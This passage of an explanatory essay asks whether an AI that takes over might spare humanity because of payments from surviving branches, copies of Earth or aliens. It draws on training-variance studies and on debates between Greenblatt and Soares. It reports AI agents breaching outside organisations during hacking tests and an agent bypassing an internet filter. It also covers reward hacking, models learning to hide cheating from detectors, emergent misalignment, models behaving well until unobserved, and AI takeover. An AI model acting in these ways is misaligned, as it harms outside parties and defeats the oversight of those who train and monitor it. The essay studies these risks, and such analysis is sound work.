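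The order in which abilities arrive seems more accidental. DeepMind became known for training agents to play games, while OpenAI had its greatest success with models trained on text, such as those behind ChatGPT. Only a few researchers made the early decisions to pursue text, so in some branches capable game-playing agents may have come first.

Clancy's most fragile category is important ideas that did not look important beforehand, since few people work on them. Some alignment ideas may belong here. Thousands of people work on making AI more capable, and far fewer on making it safe, so luck may affect safety research more than capabilities research. A single safety insight could come ten years earlier in one branch than in another. Potter is less worried about such ideas because his list includes inventions whose importance people saw only later, but he calls this weak evidence. As AI safety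 becomes a larger field, its important ideas should become harder to miss.

### Who is in charge, and how careful they are

Dafoe doesn't think competition decides everything. He told 80,000 Hours that at pivotal moments a lot depends on the ideas and character of the people in the room. This is one reason he joined DeepMind, where he could advise its founders.

A few people founded the companies that now lead the field. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI at the end of 2015, partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology. In 2021 Dario Amodei and colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic, with an emphasis on safety. If the branches split in 2010, the founders are the same people with the same worries, so Google probably has a serious rival in most branches. It is less clear that most branches also have a leading company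 founded by people who left another over how to develop AI safely.

In November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned five days later. One changed vote would have prevented the dismissal, so the board may well have kept him in many recent branches. His return was much less accidental, because hundreds of people had similar reasons to want it. Accidents can put a different person in charge of a company, but they don't as easily change what its staff and investors want.

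Governments can overrule the companies, and close elections can decide who governs. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. Independent accidents would probably not have reversed even that result, because they mostly cancel out. If 300,000 Floridians had each had an even chance of staying home, the margin would typically have varied by about 270 votes (the square root of 300,000 × 1/4). Events that affect thousands of voters together, such as a storm on election day, could change the margin by much more. Al Gore may well have won in a sizable share of the branches that split off a month or more before the vote.

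Chance can also decide whether a leader survives. In July 2024 a gunman's bullet grazed Donald Trump's ear at a rally in Pennsylvania. Where it hit depended on the gunman's hands and on how Trump happened to turn his head, and a difference of a few centimeters would have killed him. This is one of the clearest cases in recent politics where tiny physical differences could have reversed the outcome within seconds.

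### The decisions of 2026

Several AI companies deliberately slowed down during 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organization that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also kept its largest planned run of one type of training on hold until August 28.

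Anthropic had a similar problem. Its models breached three organizations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had stopped outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

We can treat these like simultaneous inventions. Two companies had the same kind of accident within a few months, which suggests that an accident like this was likely in most branches that split off in the last year or two. The date and the victims were matters of chance, but the pauses were probably less so, since any company whose software had attacked outsiders would have been under pressure to respond. The pauses are weaker evidence than two separate inventions would be, because Anthropic announced its pause almost two weeks after OpenAI did.

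OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), linked the pause to an agent in training that had got past a filter on September 20 and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Slightly different luck could have delayed the pause on the first account, since it depended on what one agent did on one day, but on the second it would have come soon anyway.

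OpenAI has since shelved a model it had planned to release in October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Google announced a new flagship model on September 30, so one company's caution may have little effect on when the most advanced systems arrive. Anthropic's managers reasoned similarly in February, when they dropped their promise to pause if safeguards were inadequate. The company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

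On September 12 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination among companies on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the outside evaluators. Altman agreed with him and promised the same for OpenAI, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. People had been calling for a slowdown for years, so in most branches somebody was probably still doing so in 2026. But a call from the head of a leading company, with an immediate promise from his main rival, depended on the decisions of far fewer people.

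On September 29, Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force. About two weeks earlier, Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, saying that the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. On October 4 he named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord depended on very few people, and a different president might have signed a binding law or nothing at all. But companies can abandon the accord, so it may not change the outcome much, however accidental it was.

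It is hard to estimate how much any of this changed the risk. Greenblatt guessed that a week of Soares's work lowers the chance of an AI takeover by about 1 in 10 trillion. At that rate, a two-week pause that gave a thousand equally useful researchers two more weeks each would lower the chance by 1 in 5 billion. The true effect could be far larger, because Greenblatt's figure was roughly the smallest that would justify Soares's career. It could also be smaller, if other companies used the two weeks to catch up.

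### How many people would have to be careful

Of the four questions, the one about control and caution bears most directly on alignment, because its answer determines whether anyone uses the available time and knowledge. Accidents also seem to matter most here. But one careful leader may not be enough if a careless rival can build the same system a few months later.

Suppose humanity succeeds only if a certain number of leaders are all unusually careful, and each is careful in 1 branch in 10, independently of the others. If three leaders have to be careful, humanity survives in at most 1 branch in 1,000. This is above the 1 in 5,000 at which survivors who pay a millionth can make up for a year's delay. If five leaders have to be careful, the share is at most 1 in 100,000, which is too low. The survivors could still pay the AI to revive people around a single star, even if as many as 15 leaders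 had to be careful.

Leaders also influence each other, as Altman's response to Amodei suggests. If the first leader is careful in 1 branch in 10, and each of the other four then has an even chance of following, all five are careful in 1 branch in 160. Competition has the opposite effect when a company's restraint makes it easier for a rival to overtake it.

These figures assume that careful people would succeed. If their chance of success is 1 in 100, the share with three independent leaders falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. If alignment is so hard that even the most careful people would succeed only once in a trillion attempts, a change of leaders can't raise the share above one in a trillion.

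## Is the outcome of alignment fixed by facts about machine learning?

A careful leader can help only if some method available to her works. Perhaps every branch has such a method or none does, and this is the strongest reason to think that q is close to 0 or 1.

Training a neural network is a very long calculation. Once the network's design, data, training procedure and random numbers are fixed, the calculation has only one correct result, just as pi has only one 10^100th digit. Whether the resulting AI has humane goals is therefore a logical fact. Branches can differ only in which of these calculations people carry out. If every calculation they might plausibly carry out produces a misaligned AI, then differences in weather, births and presidents don't change the outcome.

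Soares told Matolcsi that he wouldn't find it shocking if one kind of branch outweighed the other by a factor of about 2^75, because it would only mean that humanity had not been "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm" away from the other outcome.

His rule of thumb, that rescuing a doomed population takes about as many lucky bits as specifying a friendly AI, depends heavily on how much the population already knows. Suppose a safe design requires getting 100 yes-or-no decisions right. If the designers understand 90 and guess the other 10, they succeed in 1 branch in 1,024, which is common enough for survivors who pay a millionth of their resources to make up for a year's delay. If they understand only 25, they succeed in 2^-75 of branches.

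Nobody knows how many decisions today's methods leave to guesswork. Companies train a network on an enormous amount of human writing, which describes at length what people want, and then reward it for behavior that people approve of. If this is nearly enough to give the AI human values, only a few decisions are left to guess, but if it mostly makes the AI good at seeming to share those values, there could be a great many.

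### Where chance enters a training run

A network starts with random values for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training program then goes through the data in small batches, in random order, and changes the parameters slightly after each batch. Different starting values or a different order give a different network.

Computers usually produce these random numbers with a formula that turns one starting number, called the seed, into a long list that looks random. The same seed always gives the same list. Programmers often choose seeds out of habit. For example, *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to do research, uses the seeds 42, 1234 and 5678. A seed like this is the same in nearly all branches that split off recently, so it creates almost no variation between them. If a program instead takes its seed from the computer's clock, starting it a moment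 later gives a different network, and delays of that size arise within hours of a split.

A random seed doesn't control the small differences in timing between processors. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the last digit. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 when added from left to right, because each small number is lost in rounding. It comes to 1.01 if the two small numbers are added first. A graphics chip adds thousands of numbers at once, and the order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. Which part finishes first depends on heat, electrical noise and traffic between machines, which probably differ even between branches that split shortly before the run. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows training.

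In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested how small changes affect training. They copied a partly trained network, altered one copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order with no other noise. Early in training, altering a single parameter was enough to make the copies reach different solutions, but later the same change made little difference. Networks that had already gone through pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text, were far more stable, although extra pretraining made some language models less stable again. The gap between the copies did not grow exponentially, as differences in the weather do at first, and both copies performed about equally well.

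### Repeating the same training

Kwok and colleagues' result leaves open whether the different solutions also behave differently in ways that matter for safety. Other researchers have studied this by repeating the same training with different seeds. In 2022, one group released 25 copies of BERT, an early language model, trained this way. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did the same for models more like today's, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Models of the same size got nearly the same average scores on multiple-choice tests, but they agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 50 runs stood out. Both were at the largest size and had sudden spikes in their error during training.

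Refusals follow a similar pattern. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 150 small models, covering 25 mixtures of training data, three pretraining seeds for each mixture, and two safety-training seeds for each pretrained model. They gave every model the same 3,212 harmful requests, 20 times each, and recorded how often it failed to refuse. They compared the models request by request, using a correlation that is 1 when two models fail on exactly the same requests.

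The correlation was 0.984 between models that shared a pretraining run, 0.811 between models with the same data but different pretraining seeds, and 0.779 between models with different data. So differences in which requests models fail on come mostly from randomness in pretraining, and hardly at all from the choice of data.

Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed. The resulting models correlated at 0.844 with the original and with each other, only a little above the 0.814 for new seeds with the same data. Since the two repeats used the same hardware and software, rounding differences alone made them differ. A seed chosen by habit therefore determines much less than it seems to, unless the engineers also force the machines to add numbers in a fixed order. Even then, branches that split a month before anyone collected the data would train on slightly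 different web pages.

The choice of data matters more for how often a model fails. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in that rate to the data mixture, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the safety training, though each figure is very uncertain. Chance therefore matters about as much as the choice of data. But neither changed the rate by much. An automatic judge found that the models failed to refuse 53% of the time on average, and a single model's rate was typically within 3 or 4 percentage points of the average for its data. (The judge missed many refusals, and a check by hand put the true average closer to 28%.)

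Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also found that chance changed the size of a problem without removing it. They fine-tuned two models (trained them further) on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, using five random seeds for each combination. In every case, the models complied with more unsafe requests than before. In the combination with the widest spread, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed.

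### Misalignment from a narrow lesson

Refusing a request is only loosely related to having good goals. Emergent misalignment is a closer comparison. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on something narrow, such as computer code with security holes, starts to give hostile or deceptive answers about unrelated things. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, the OpenAI model in which researchers first found it, then tested 12 openly available models with two seeds each. They scored answers from 0 to 10, with 10 for full alignment, and compared each model fine-tuned on insecure code with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code model scored.

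| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed | Clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | both seeds |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | second seed only |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | second seed only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | second seed only |

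The other seven models, with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, showed no statistically significant effect with either seed. Three of the 12 models showed a significant effect with only one seed, but all three moved in the same direction with both. Small differences could determine significance: Llama-3.1-70B's 0.99 fell just short of the threshold, while Qwen3-235B's 1.02 passed it. The differences between models are larger than those between seeds, and the larger models were generally more susceptible.

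Timing varied more. The misalignment usually appeared late in the fine-tuning, after the models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-coding skill, so stopping early could avoid it. For DeepSeek-V3.1 the last safe point was step 8 of 40 with both seeds, but for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A company that had decided to stop training Qwen3-235B at step 20 would probably have had a safe model in some branches and a misaligned one in others, even if everyone at the company had acted identically.

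*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured this kind of variation in timing. The researchers rewarded models for writing programs that passed automatic tests, but left loopholes that let a model cheat, for example by supplying its own tests. They recorded the first training step at which a model cheated in at least half of its attempts. They ran eight training recipes ten times each. If we split a recipe's ten runs into two groups of five, the groups' median steps typically differ by about 24%.

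The training recipe had a larger effect. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to pick four orderings of the programming problems, which delayed the cheating by 97% on average compared with four that were more ordinary. Starting with the easy problems made the cheating start earlier. So did letting the model make more attempts at each problem, presumably because a rare trick is then more likely to appear and earn a reward. As with simultaneous inventions, a trick that earns reward tends to turn up eventually, and luck affects when.

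Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, offer the best evidence for uniform outcomes. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under several schedules, which control how much the parameters change at each stage. They looked for a version that learned the bad advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no clear case, and the apparent advantages shrank as they asked more test questions. This fits what Kwok and colleagues found about the stability of pretrained networks, since every run started from the same finished model. The study didn't test whether a second pretraining run would have produced a model that reacted differently.

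### Small choices that nobody thinks about

The results of an alignment method can depend on details that its name leaves out. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models, and found that both processes depend strongly on superficial features of the training examples. Much of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

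*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of one pretraining run that differ only in the last portion of their data. After the first stage of further training, the six were closely matched in refusals and ability. The same second stage, which trains a model to prefer some answers to others, then made their refusals diverge. The ratio of variation between versions to variation between repeated runs of the same version rose about fivefold.

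Both results suggest that two companies could believe they were using the same method and get different outcomes, because their examples differed in length or their last few weeks of data came from different sources. People may choose such details without much thought, so they are more likely to differ between branches than the large decisions about who builds AI and when. If alignment depends on these details, the outcome could vary a good deal between branches even with the same facts about machine learning in every branch.

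### What this implies for the surviving share

Suppose that the first AI able to take over comes from one of several methods. Let w be the share of branches in which people use a given method, and s the share of that method's runs that produce an aligned AI. Then

q = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + ...,

with one term for each method. Each s is a logical fact. The share of starting points from which a method succeeds is as fixed as the share of 7s among the first million digits of pi. Which run a branch gets depends on seeds and hardware, and each w depends on the accidents of history.

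If the most common method has an s of 0.2, q is close to 20% even if every company, law and researcher is the same in every branch. After a takeover, there would still be many surviving branches that could pay the AI. If every method has an s of either 0.999 or 10^-12, q is almost exactly the share of branches that use a method with the higher s. When nobody has such a method, q is about 10^-12. Ben, who thought alignment was either easy or extremely hard, was in effect unsure about the values of s.

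Variation between runs helps only if some runs produce a safe model. In the widest spread that Fraser and colleagues found, compliance with unsafe requests ranged from 73% to 82% over five runs, which is typical of a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. If we count a model as safe when it complies with fewer than half of the unsafe requests, a safe run would have to fall about seven standard deviations below the average, which would happen in roughly one run in a trillion. Survivors that rare could pay an AI to revive people around a single star, but they couldn't compensate it for a year's delay.

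A calculation like this can't be trusted far from the average, because training sometimes has accidents, like the spikes in van der Wal and colleagues' two unusual runs. A rare accident might produce a safe model much more often than once in a trillion runs. The safety experiments are too small to show how often this happens, since none repeated a recipe much more than ten times. If a method succeeded in 1 run out of 5,000, ten runs would miss it 99.8% of the time, and researchers would need about 15,000 failures in a row to be 95% sure that the share was lower. Ten failures only show that s is probably below a quarter. So even if every run in these experiments gave the same result, we couldn't tell whether q is too low for surviving worlds to pay for anything or high enough for them to pay for everybody's survival.

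Testing can increase q. Suppose that 1 training run in 100 produces an aligned AI, and that a company retrains until a model passes a test which every aligned model passes and 1 misaligned model in 10 also passes. Then about 9% of the models that pass are aligned, up from 1% without the test. The danger is that the other 91% are misaligned and the company thinks they are safe. Deng and colleagues note that adding a cheating detector to the reward itself can teach models to hide their cheating.

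Needing several successes has the opposite effect, as it did when several leaders all had to be careful. If humanity builds 12 systems that could each take over, and each independently has a 50% chance of being aligned, all 12 are aligned in 1 branch out of 4,096. But the chances would not be independent if the companies built later systems from the same pretrained model.

### How much carries over to a system that could take control

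None of the models in these experiments was capable of a takeover. Chang and colleagues stopped at 1 billion parameters because comparing pretraining runs requires several of them, and each takes a lot of computing. They cite a project that pretrained ten models of 7 billion parameters, each of which took about 15,000 GPU-hours. The effect of the pretraining run was about as strong at 1 billion parameters as at 150 million, which is some reason to expect it in larger models, but the largest models are hundreds of times bigger than 1 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein studied models that large, but they varied only the fine-tuning.

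A powerful AI's goals might vary between training runs, like the list of requests on which a model fails, which changed with every pretraining run. Or they might be nearly the same each time, like the direction in which a model moved after bad training. Broad traits such as power-seeking seem more likely to be consistent, because a reward that favors them does so in every run, while an AI's particular tastes seem more likely to vary. If both guesses are right, most branches that use the same method would have misaligned AIs with different tastes. That is the worst combination for the survivors, who would be rare and have many goals to sample. But a system that understands its situation may behave well until it has an opportunity to do otherwise, and none of these experiments would detect that.

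Chance also enters when people use a finished model, because language models pick their words partly at random. This randomness probably saves few branches. About 500 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack happened anyway. Suppose that 10 million copies of a misaligned AI are running, and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of trying to take over. Only about 1 branch in 22,000 would have no attempt in a given year.

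Luck in training can matter only for branches that split off early enough. In Chang and colleagues' tests, models built from one pretraining run behaved almost identically, whatever random seed was used in their safety training. So if a company finishes pretraining in March and the model takes over in June, the branches that split off in April all contain nearly the same model, and only different decisions about further training or release could save them. Later systems might add little more luck. An AI that helps train its successors could repeat the training until it got one that shared its goals, in which case the outcome would depend mostly on the run that produced the first such AI.

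## Can distant civilizations stand in for missing branches?

If nearly every branch that starts from here ends in a takeover, civilizations that never shared a history with ours might still pay the AI to spare humans. Space may be large enough to contain other Earths and a great many alien species, most of them too far away for anyone here ever to see. The AI could never meet them, so it would have to bargain with them as it would with other branches, by predicting what they will do.

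### Copies of the Earth

Astronomers can see only the part of space from which light has had time to reach us. They have found no sign of an edge, and their measurements fit a space that goes on forever, though no measurement could prove that it does. Inflation, the leading theory of the universe's first moments, usually predicts an infinite space with matter scattered at random throughout.

Such a space would contain copies of us. A region of limited size and energy has only a finite number of distinguishable states, so among infinitely many regions, the state of ours occurs repeatedly. The cosmologist Max Tegmark, who calls these distant regions a Level I multiverse, estimated in 2003 that a person's nearest exact copy is about 10^(10^29) meters away.

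The copies could replace Everett branches for somebody who doesn't believe in many worlds. Suppose a quantum coin lands only one way each time, and a woman here flips one and gets tails. Infinitely many copies of her flip identical coins in the same situation, and half get heads. Tegmark and another cosmologist, Anthony Aguirre, have argued that in a space like this, the fraction of copies who see a result matches the probability the Born rule gives it. A surviving share of 20% would then mean that a fifth of the planets exactly like today's Earth go on to align their AI. The trade is between distant planets instead of branches, and the arithmetic is the same.

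For the same reason, copies can't make up for a low surviving share. Out of N copies of today's Earth, q × N survive and (1 − q) × N fail, so the ratio of survivors to failures is q/(1 − q) however large N is. If q is 2^-75, then 10^30 copies of the Earth include about 26 million survivors, but each survivor has about 4 × 10^22 failed copies to rescue. If there are infinitely many copies, the AI has to compare the densities of survivors and failures in space, which gives the same ratio. Planets that matched ours only until 1820 are no better than branches that split off in 1820.

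### What aliens can change

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt pointed out that even if species similar to ours always fail at alignment, more competent aliens might rescue us. He added that depending on this would be even worse than depending on surviving humans. Habryka doubted that competent aliens would help, but said he hadn't thought very hard about it.

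Members of an alien species might live for five centuries and worry more about the distant future than we do. The species might have a single government, or so little coal that its industry took a thousand years to develop. It might understand its own brain long before it could make a fast chip. So aliens would probably differ greatly from humans in how often they try each method of building AI, and a method that hardly any human branch would use could be the usual one on another planet.

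Whether a given method works is still a fact about algorithms, and those facts are the same everywhere.

| | Chance events | History | Facts of logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branches that split off recently | vary | almost the same | the same |
| Branches that split off long ago | vary | varies after the split | the same |
| Exact copies of today's Earth | vary from today | the same until today | the same |
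| Aliens | vary | varies completely, including biology | the same |

Suppose every alignment method that an evolved species might plausibly use succeeds once in a trillion attempts. Then about one alien civilization in a trillion survives, and the AI finds no more payers among them than among our own branches.

Between that case and an easy one, how much aliens can help depends on how much more they vary than human histories do. In the bell-curve model from earlier, a surviving share of 2^-75 means that the average branch falls 9.9 standard deviations short of success. Suppose that alien species are on average no better at alignment than humanity but vary three times as widely. The threshold is then only 3.3 of their standard deviations away, and about 1 species in 2,000 passes it. Survivors that common could make up for a year's delay by paying a millionth of what they own. But if the threshold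 is three times as far from the average, aliens too survive in only a 2^-75 share of cases. The factor of three is a guess, because nobody has observed an alien species, but species with separate origins do seem likely to differ a good deal more than branches of one species.

### The insurance pool

Aliens also need a reason to pay. Greenblatt proposed an insurance agreement among the many civilizations whose people care a lot about not dying but haven't yet learned about the dangers of AI, and so can't tell how competent their civilization will turn out to be. They would all like an agreement in which any member that succeeds spends at least a thousandth of its resources on rescuing members that fail, provided that those members would have done the same. The civilizations that turn out to be competent then pay the AIs that defeated the rest.

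The members can't communicate, so each works out for itself what the agreement would be, and those that succeed keep to it. Greenblatt thinks we don't need to settle the details now, because only survivors have to carry them out. He doesn't recommend the scheme, since he isn't sure it would be worth the resources.

Members with worse prospects would have to pay more. Greenblatt thinks even people who put the chance of a takeover at 80% or 90% might accept a higher premium if they badly want to live. They would give up a small part of a universe they don't expect to win.

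The formula for branches also works for the pool. If a share Q of the members succeeds and each successful member pays a fraction f of its universe, every AI that has defeated a member can expect to receive f × Q/(1 − Q) of a universe. If 1 member in 1,000 succeeds and pays a millionth, each AI receives about one part in a billion. That is five times what it loses by delaying its expansion for a year.

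Greenblatt picked 1 in 1,000 with Soares in mind. He took Soares's probability of a takeover to be about 85%, and thought Soares should find it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of the civilizations he would judge about as competent as ours lose control. Even in the worst tenth of the cases in which our own world loses control, Greenblatt expected more than 0.1% of the others to survive. He added that humanity has a 15% chance of being one of the payers on these numbers, so it wouldn't be joining the pool under false pretenses.

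Whether Q could be much lower than that depends on why members fail. Fire insurance works because a town's houses rarely burn down on the same night, but an insurer can't pay if a flood destroys every house at once. A civilization that fails because of a corrupt government or an unlucky training run is like a house that burns down, since other members had better luck. If a fact about algorithms makes alignment nearly impossible, nearly all members fail together, as in the flood.

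Soares thinks something like the flood is fairly likely. Much of his probability of doom is on worlds where dath ilan, Yudkowsky's fictional Earth, could handle the problem and our civilization is nowhere near handling it. He argues that if humanity joins with aliens who look about as doomed as we do, the pool is little better than one made up of human branches that split off in the last 12,000 years. This is a strong objection to a pool limited to species at our apparent level. It is weaker against a pool that includes civilizations like dath ilan, but they would have to be willing to join.

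### Would the competent join?

Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a huge tumor in his throat. Healthy people won't share an insurance pool with him, though they may give him money as charity. Similarly, a civilization that can estimate its own chances of survival a little better than we can will notice that they are good before it pays anyone.

Greenblatt answered that the time to join is age ten, before anyone has started smoking. In his example, every child in a selfish society has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. If they all promise at ten to give up a millionth of any such fortune, those who stay poor can have excellent health insurance. Real people also try to buy life insurance while young, before they know how their health will turn out.

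Soares expects competent civilizations to be suspicious of such a deal, because they gain from it only if they ignore what they already know about themselves. He also thinks they have better ways to spend money on insurance. Suppose a successful civilization contains a few rogues who might have launched an AI too early. It can work out exactly what that AI would have wanted and make a deal with it directly, which protects its own people instead of strangers. Soares guesses that there are enough such opportunities to use up the whole budget.

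A commenter called JamesFaville offered a partial reply. He argued that the parties to the deal are the aligned AIs that the civilizations would go on to build, which could look for each other, rather than present-day people, who can't see any aliens or make their choices depend on what aliens do. Soares had argued that a competent civilization can hardly set aside its own competence while it reasons about the offer. JamesFaville thought an aligned AI wouldn't have this difficulty, since its ability to think doesn't depend on how likely its makers were to succeed. It would still have to set aside something it could work out, as an updateless agent does. He guessed that humanity has about a 30% chance of surviving to a substantial extent through some such insurance if nothing that takes fewer resources works.

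### Charity from strangers

Soares expects competent civilizations to look back at the points where their own history could have gone wrong and to pay for people in those branches, without any promise. He doubts that they would do the same for aliens. Strangers have a great many doomed species to choose from, and humanity does little to earn their help. (This is the complaint he made with the child and the fireman.)

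The AI's incentive depends on whether survivors pay AIs that spare people, and how much, not on whether the payment is insurance or charity. Soares doubted that, if our own branch fails, humanity survives in anything like 1% of the branches that have split off in the past 12,000 years. But he was willing to assume that evolved life, mostly not human, secures the region around it about 1% of the time. If so, survivors could compensate AIs for a year's delay by spending one part in 50 million of their resources on strangers. Greenblatt had assumed they would spend a millionth. Soares was skeptical of that figure because he expected survivors to concentrate on creatures more like themselves, and Greenblatt partly conceded that paying for one's own kind has a clearer justification.

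In the discussion under Soares's earlier essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter others addressed as Paul argued that small amounts of charity are common. He estimated that the AI gains only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. A trillionth of humanity's resources, he pointed out, is about $100 a year, and people would readily spend more than that on helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If 1% of civilizations survive and each gives a trillionth, about 20 million stars' worth of payment is available for every defeated species. That would easily cover reviving people on one star, but not a year's delay.

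Paul also thought a tiny amount of care could come from evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents choose elsewhere. If an AI helps evolved civilizations with what they care about most, it should expect that agents who reason as it does, including some who control distant regions, are also helping strangers with their goals. The AI doesn't need to predict any particular payer, but it has to reason this way and care about places it will never see. Soares said the idea had looked like mumbo jumbo to him whenever he examined it closely, but he didn't explain why in that discussion.

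Soares set out what he took Greenblatt's proposal to imply. Each survivor pays a millionth of its resources, 1 pool member in 1,000 survives, and the AI demands 1,000 times more to cover the distance, the cost of arranging the deal and rival offers. That leaves humans one part in a trillion of a universe, or about two billion stars. This share is 200 times too small to make up for a year's delay, so the extra factor of 1,000 decides whether the pool can keep people on Earth or only have them revived elsewhere. Soares didn't derive that factor, and nobody knows what an AI would charge.

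Soares also worried that aliens would buy the wrong thing. For example, they might give every human freedom and a budget of wishes in a way that many would not survive. This danger is real if aliens design our future, but smaller if they only pay the AI to leave people alone. At the end of the exchange, Greenblatt agreed that kindness is more likely than insurance to lead to human survival. As a wild guess, he put the chance that insurance matters at 35% on his own view of the odds and 20% on Soares's.

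### How common are civilizations?

In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues published a model of what they call grabby civilizations, which expand at close to the highest possible speed, last a very long time, visibly change the space they occupy, and keep new civilizations from arising in it. The model starts from an older argument that intelligent life has to pass several very unlikely steps, such as the origin of life itself. With n such steps, the chance that a planet has produced intelligent life by time t grows in proportion to t^n. If there are several steps, most civilizations should appear late, on planets that stay habitable far longer than the Earth, which makes humanity surprisingly early.

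Humanity's early appearance would be unsurprising if grabby civilizations fill the universe soon on a cosmic timescale, because no new civilizations could appear after that. On that assumption, Hanson and his colleagues estimate that our descendants would meet a grabby civilization in 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each grabby civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 10 million galaxies.

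The model depends heavily on that assumption, because the date humanity appeared is a single observation. If civilizations that expand forever don't exist, humanity may simply be early. If they exist but prefer to leave little trace, we might not notice them, and the model would give the wrong distances.

In 2019, Lukas Finnveden instead started with enormous uncertainty about how easily life begins, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. He assumed that some civilizations spread at 80% of the speed of light, in which case civilizations can't be very common, because no aliens have reached our galaxy. He also used the self-indication assumption, which treats our existence as evidence for theories that predict more observers like us. This raises the estimate of how common civilizations are to about the highest level consistent with that observation. On average, other civilizations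 would already have taken 95% of the space our descendants could reach by the time our descendants arrived. If humanity never left home, others would eventually take about 70% of the remaining 5%.

People who reject the self-indication assumption can conclude from the same observations that life is probably very rare, as Sandberg, Drexler and Ord did in 2018. So the estimates differ largely because of a philosophical dispute about what we can infer from our own existence.

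None of this shows what share of civilizations survive their AI. Hanson's and Finnveden's estimates count civilizations that spread through space, and an AI that has killed its makers could spread as well as they would have. A universe with more civilizations has more payers but proportionally more AIs to pay, so density cancels out, as N did for the copies of the Earth. Whether any payers exist depends on density only if space is finite. For example, if each civilization has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving and the whole universe contains only 1,000 civilizations, there is a 90% chance that none survived.

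Crowding does increase the share of territory an AI loses by sparing people. Suppose an AI and its neighbors both expand at close to the speed of light and will meet when each has traveled R light-years. If the AI starts a year late, its neighbors gain half a light-year on every side, and it loses about 1.5/R of its territory. With Hanson's range of dates, R is between 200 million and 2 billion light-years, so the loss is between one part in 130 million and one part in 1.3 billion. This rough estimate ignores the expansion of space. Survivors who pay a millionth would then have to make up at least 1 in 130 civilizations if R is 200 million light-years, or 1 in 1,300 if R is 2 billion. Greenblatt's 1 in 1,000 is enough only if the neighbors are far away.

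Careful civilizations lose little by being slow. One that spent an extra thousand years on alignment would lose about one part in 130,000 of its territory, even with the closest neighbors. So survivors should be about as rich as the AIs they pay, even if they survived by taking their time.

With neighbors this close, an AI would eventually meet some of them and could trade with them in the ordinary way. Most payers in the insurance pool are much farther away. An AI that cares only about the galaxies it can reach has nothing to gain from those distant payers, unless it suspects that it is in one of their simulations.

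### How much weight the payments deserve

Greenblatt returned to the subject in 2025 in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research. He thinks it about 85% likely that an AI that takes over would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive. That estimate covers acausal trade, in which parties the AI never meets would pay it, but also two other possible motives: the AI might care about people a little because of its training, or it might expect to meet aliens who would pay it directly. He gave no separate number for acausal trade.

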